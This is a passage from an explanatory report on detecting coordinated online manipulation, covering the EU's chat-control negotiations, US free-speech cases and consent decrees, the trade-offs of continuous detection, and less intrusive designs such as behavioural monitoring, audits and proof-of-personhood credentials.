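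Negotiators are also working on a permanent law, which its critics call "chat control". *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November they had provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine governments wanted providers to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending sexual abuse. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users and only with a judge's approval (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

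Protection for encryption is still uncertain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow software to check messages on people's phones before they are encrypted. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary rules continue until 3 April 2028.

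None of these proposals concerns political manipulation. Grooming is the closest comparison because software has to interpret a conversation to detect it, whereas it can detect known images by comparing files with a list of confirmed ones. A law that allowed searches for grooming would establish conversation-reading software in private messaging, and later governments could try to use it for other purposes. Manipulation would be even harder to detect than grooming, since people disagree much more about what it is.

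### What American law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do about speech, but it doesn't restrict private companies. A platform can remove a network of fake accounts even if every post is lawful. Officials can try to persuade a platform to do so, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they can't coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

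It's less clear when repeated requests amount to coercion, and *Murthy v. Missouri* didn't settle the question. Two states and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they couldn't seek an injunction because they hadn't shown that the government's conduct was likely to harm them in the future, so it didn't decide whether officials had broken the law.

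The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, lasts ten years and bars three agencies, including the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, from threatening five platforms with punishment to get the plaintiffs' posts removed. The agencies also can't dictate or veto the platforms' moderation decisions, but they can still give the platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The decree states that it isn't evidence for the plaintiffs' allegations.

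*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) argues that politicians and partisan media have presented such settlements as proof of a censorship programme that no court found. The wording of the Murthy v. Missouri decree supports this argument. A second settlement, with the conservative outlet The Daily Wire and others, restricts the State Department more broadly until 2036. The department can't fund or promote tools intended to suppress, downgrade or fact-check the lawful speech of Americans or American media, but it can still develop tools against foreign threats.

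An official who spots a network of suspected Russian accounts can therefore still tell X about it. But American users often repeat a foreign campaign's claims, so some of the suspected accounts may belong to Americans. DiResta expects the State Department settlement to increase the legal and political risk of any work that someone could later say affected American speech. Officials may become more cautious about sharing even good leads.

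### For and against continuous detection

The main argument for continuous detection is speed. The claim in the false video about James Talarico spread from X to chatbots within a day. An investigation that started only after complaints might have finished after the election. Complaints are also unreliable, because people can't easily tell when somebody has manipulated them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to run coordination detectors continuously, with outside audits. Supporters can add that removing accounts for lying about who runs them doesn't suppress an opinion, because real people remain free to express it.

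Civil-liberties groups object that indiscriminate scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, told Reuter that mass surveillance without suspicion is incompatible with the rule of law even when providers carry it out voluntarily. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against such scanning, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU in December 2026 to abandon it. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports on an earlier letter, in which nearly 500 researchers argued that the technology can't work reliably across hundreds of millions of users and that small changes to an image can defeat it.

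Scientists also warned that scanning the EU's messages on just one app would cause millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what that estimate was based on. The estimate is at least arithmetically plausible, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a billion messages gives a million errors. More broadly, the Centre argues that radar guns and airport scanners make mistakes too, and that society manages those mistakes with procedures instead of abandoning the technology. It points out that providers have long matched images against known abuse material without causing the many false accusations that were predicted.

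That is a good argument for image matching, where a reviewer can usually confirm a match by looking. It is much weaker for manipulation, because a reviewer who examines a suspicious account may still not know who runs it.

Mistakes also need to be corrected quickly. If a platform wrongly suspends a local campaign group a week before an election and restores its account ten days later, the group has won its appeal but missed the last week of the campaign. A fast detector therefore needs an equally fast appeal process, at least during elections.

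Supporters and critics of monitoring are often arguing about different kinds. The best case for continuous detection concerns public accounts on platforms that already hold the data, while the most serious objections concern private messages and governments that punish opinions. A person can consistently support the first kind of monitoring and oppose the second. But the two are difficult to keep separate, and the repeated extensions of a temporary scanning law give critics some reason to doubt that legislators will do so.

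### Less intrusive designs

Monitors could analyse only behaviour, such as when accounts post and which links they share. Because the software then doesn't interpret anyone's opinions, it is harder to aim at a particular view. But a coordination network shows who acts with whom, which may be more sensitive than the posts themselves for a union or a protest movement. Operators can also easily disguise their timing, as the Telegram experiment showed.

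Reporting only aggregate statistics avoids accusing individuals, but it can still misrepresent a community. If an analyst counted the Telegram flags, 29% of open-source intelligence channels would appear manipulative, compared with 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, even if no channel in either group belonged to a campaign. To correct the totals, the analyst would need a separate false-positive rate for each community.

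Whether processing messages on the user's device protects privacy depends on where the results go. If an assistant warns only its user, and the user can switch it off, nobody else learns anything. If the phone reports matches to a company or the police, encryption no longer keeps the conversation private. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that this second kind of scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The code could be almost identical in both cases, so the user would need to be able to verify what the software sends and who controls the list of things it looks for.

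Publishing audits of detectors' errors would help address the uneven error rates between communities. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone who uses detectors like theirs report errors separately for each community and have people review the flags. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy for each official EU language, but political communities don't divide neatly by language.

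An audit needs about 50 innocent accounts from each community to tell a false-positive rate of 30% from one of 2%. Large platforms need much lower rates, and telling 1% from 0.1% takes about a thousand accounts per community. Auditors also need to know each account's politics. They could avoid profiling private users by testing the detector on parties, unions, newspapers and campaign groups that state their views openly. Private users may behave differently from organisations, so the audit could miss some errors, but it would still show whether a detector flags one side's activists more often than the other's.

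Proof-of-personhood schemes try to limit fake accounts without monitoring what people post. An issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who hasn't registered before, then gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the credential lets them prove this to a platform without revealing their name, and use a different pseudonym on each platform so that companies can't link their accounts. An operator would need a thousand people's credentials to run a thousand verified accounts.

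The privacy risk shifts to the issuer, which must check identity documents or a physical trait such as the iris. People whose iris scans leak can't change their irises as they would a password. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company behind Worldcoin, an iris-scanning scheme, to stop collecting scans in the country. A government that issues the credentials could also deny them to its critics, and a badly designed scheme could let it link critics to their pseudonyms.

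These schemes also can't show who is paying or directing a person. Operators can rent credentials from people who need money, and a "water army" of employees can use their own. Platforms could limit the harm by making verification optional and using it only to relax other checks, for example by letting a verified account post more often before a detector flags it. Dissidents could then post without being verified, although detectors would flag them more readily than verified users.
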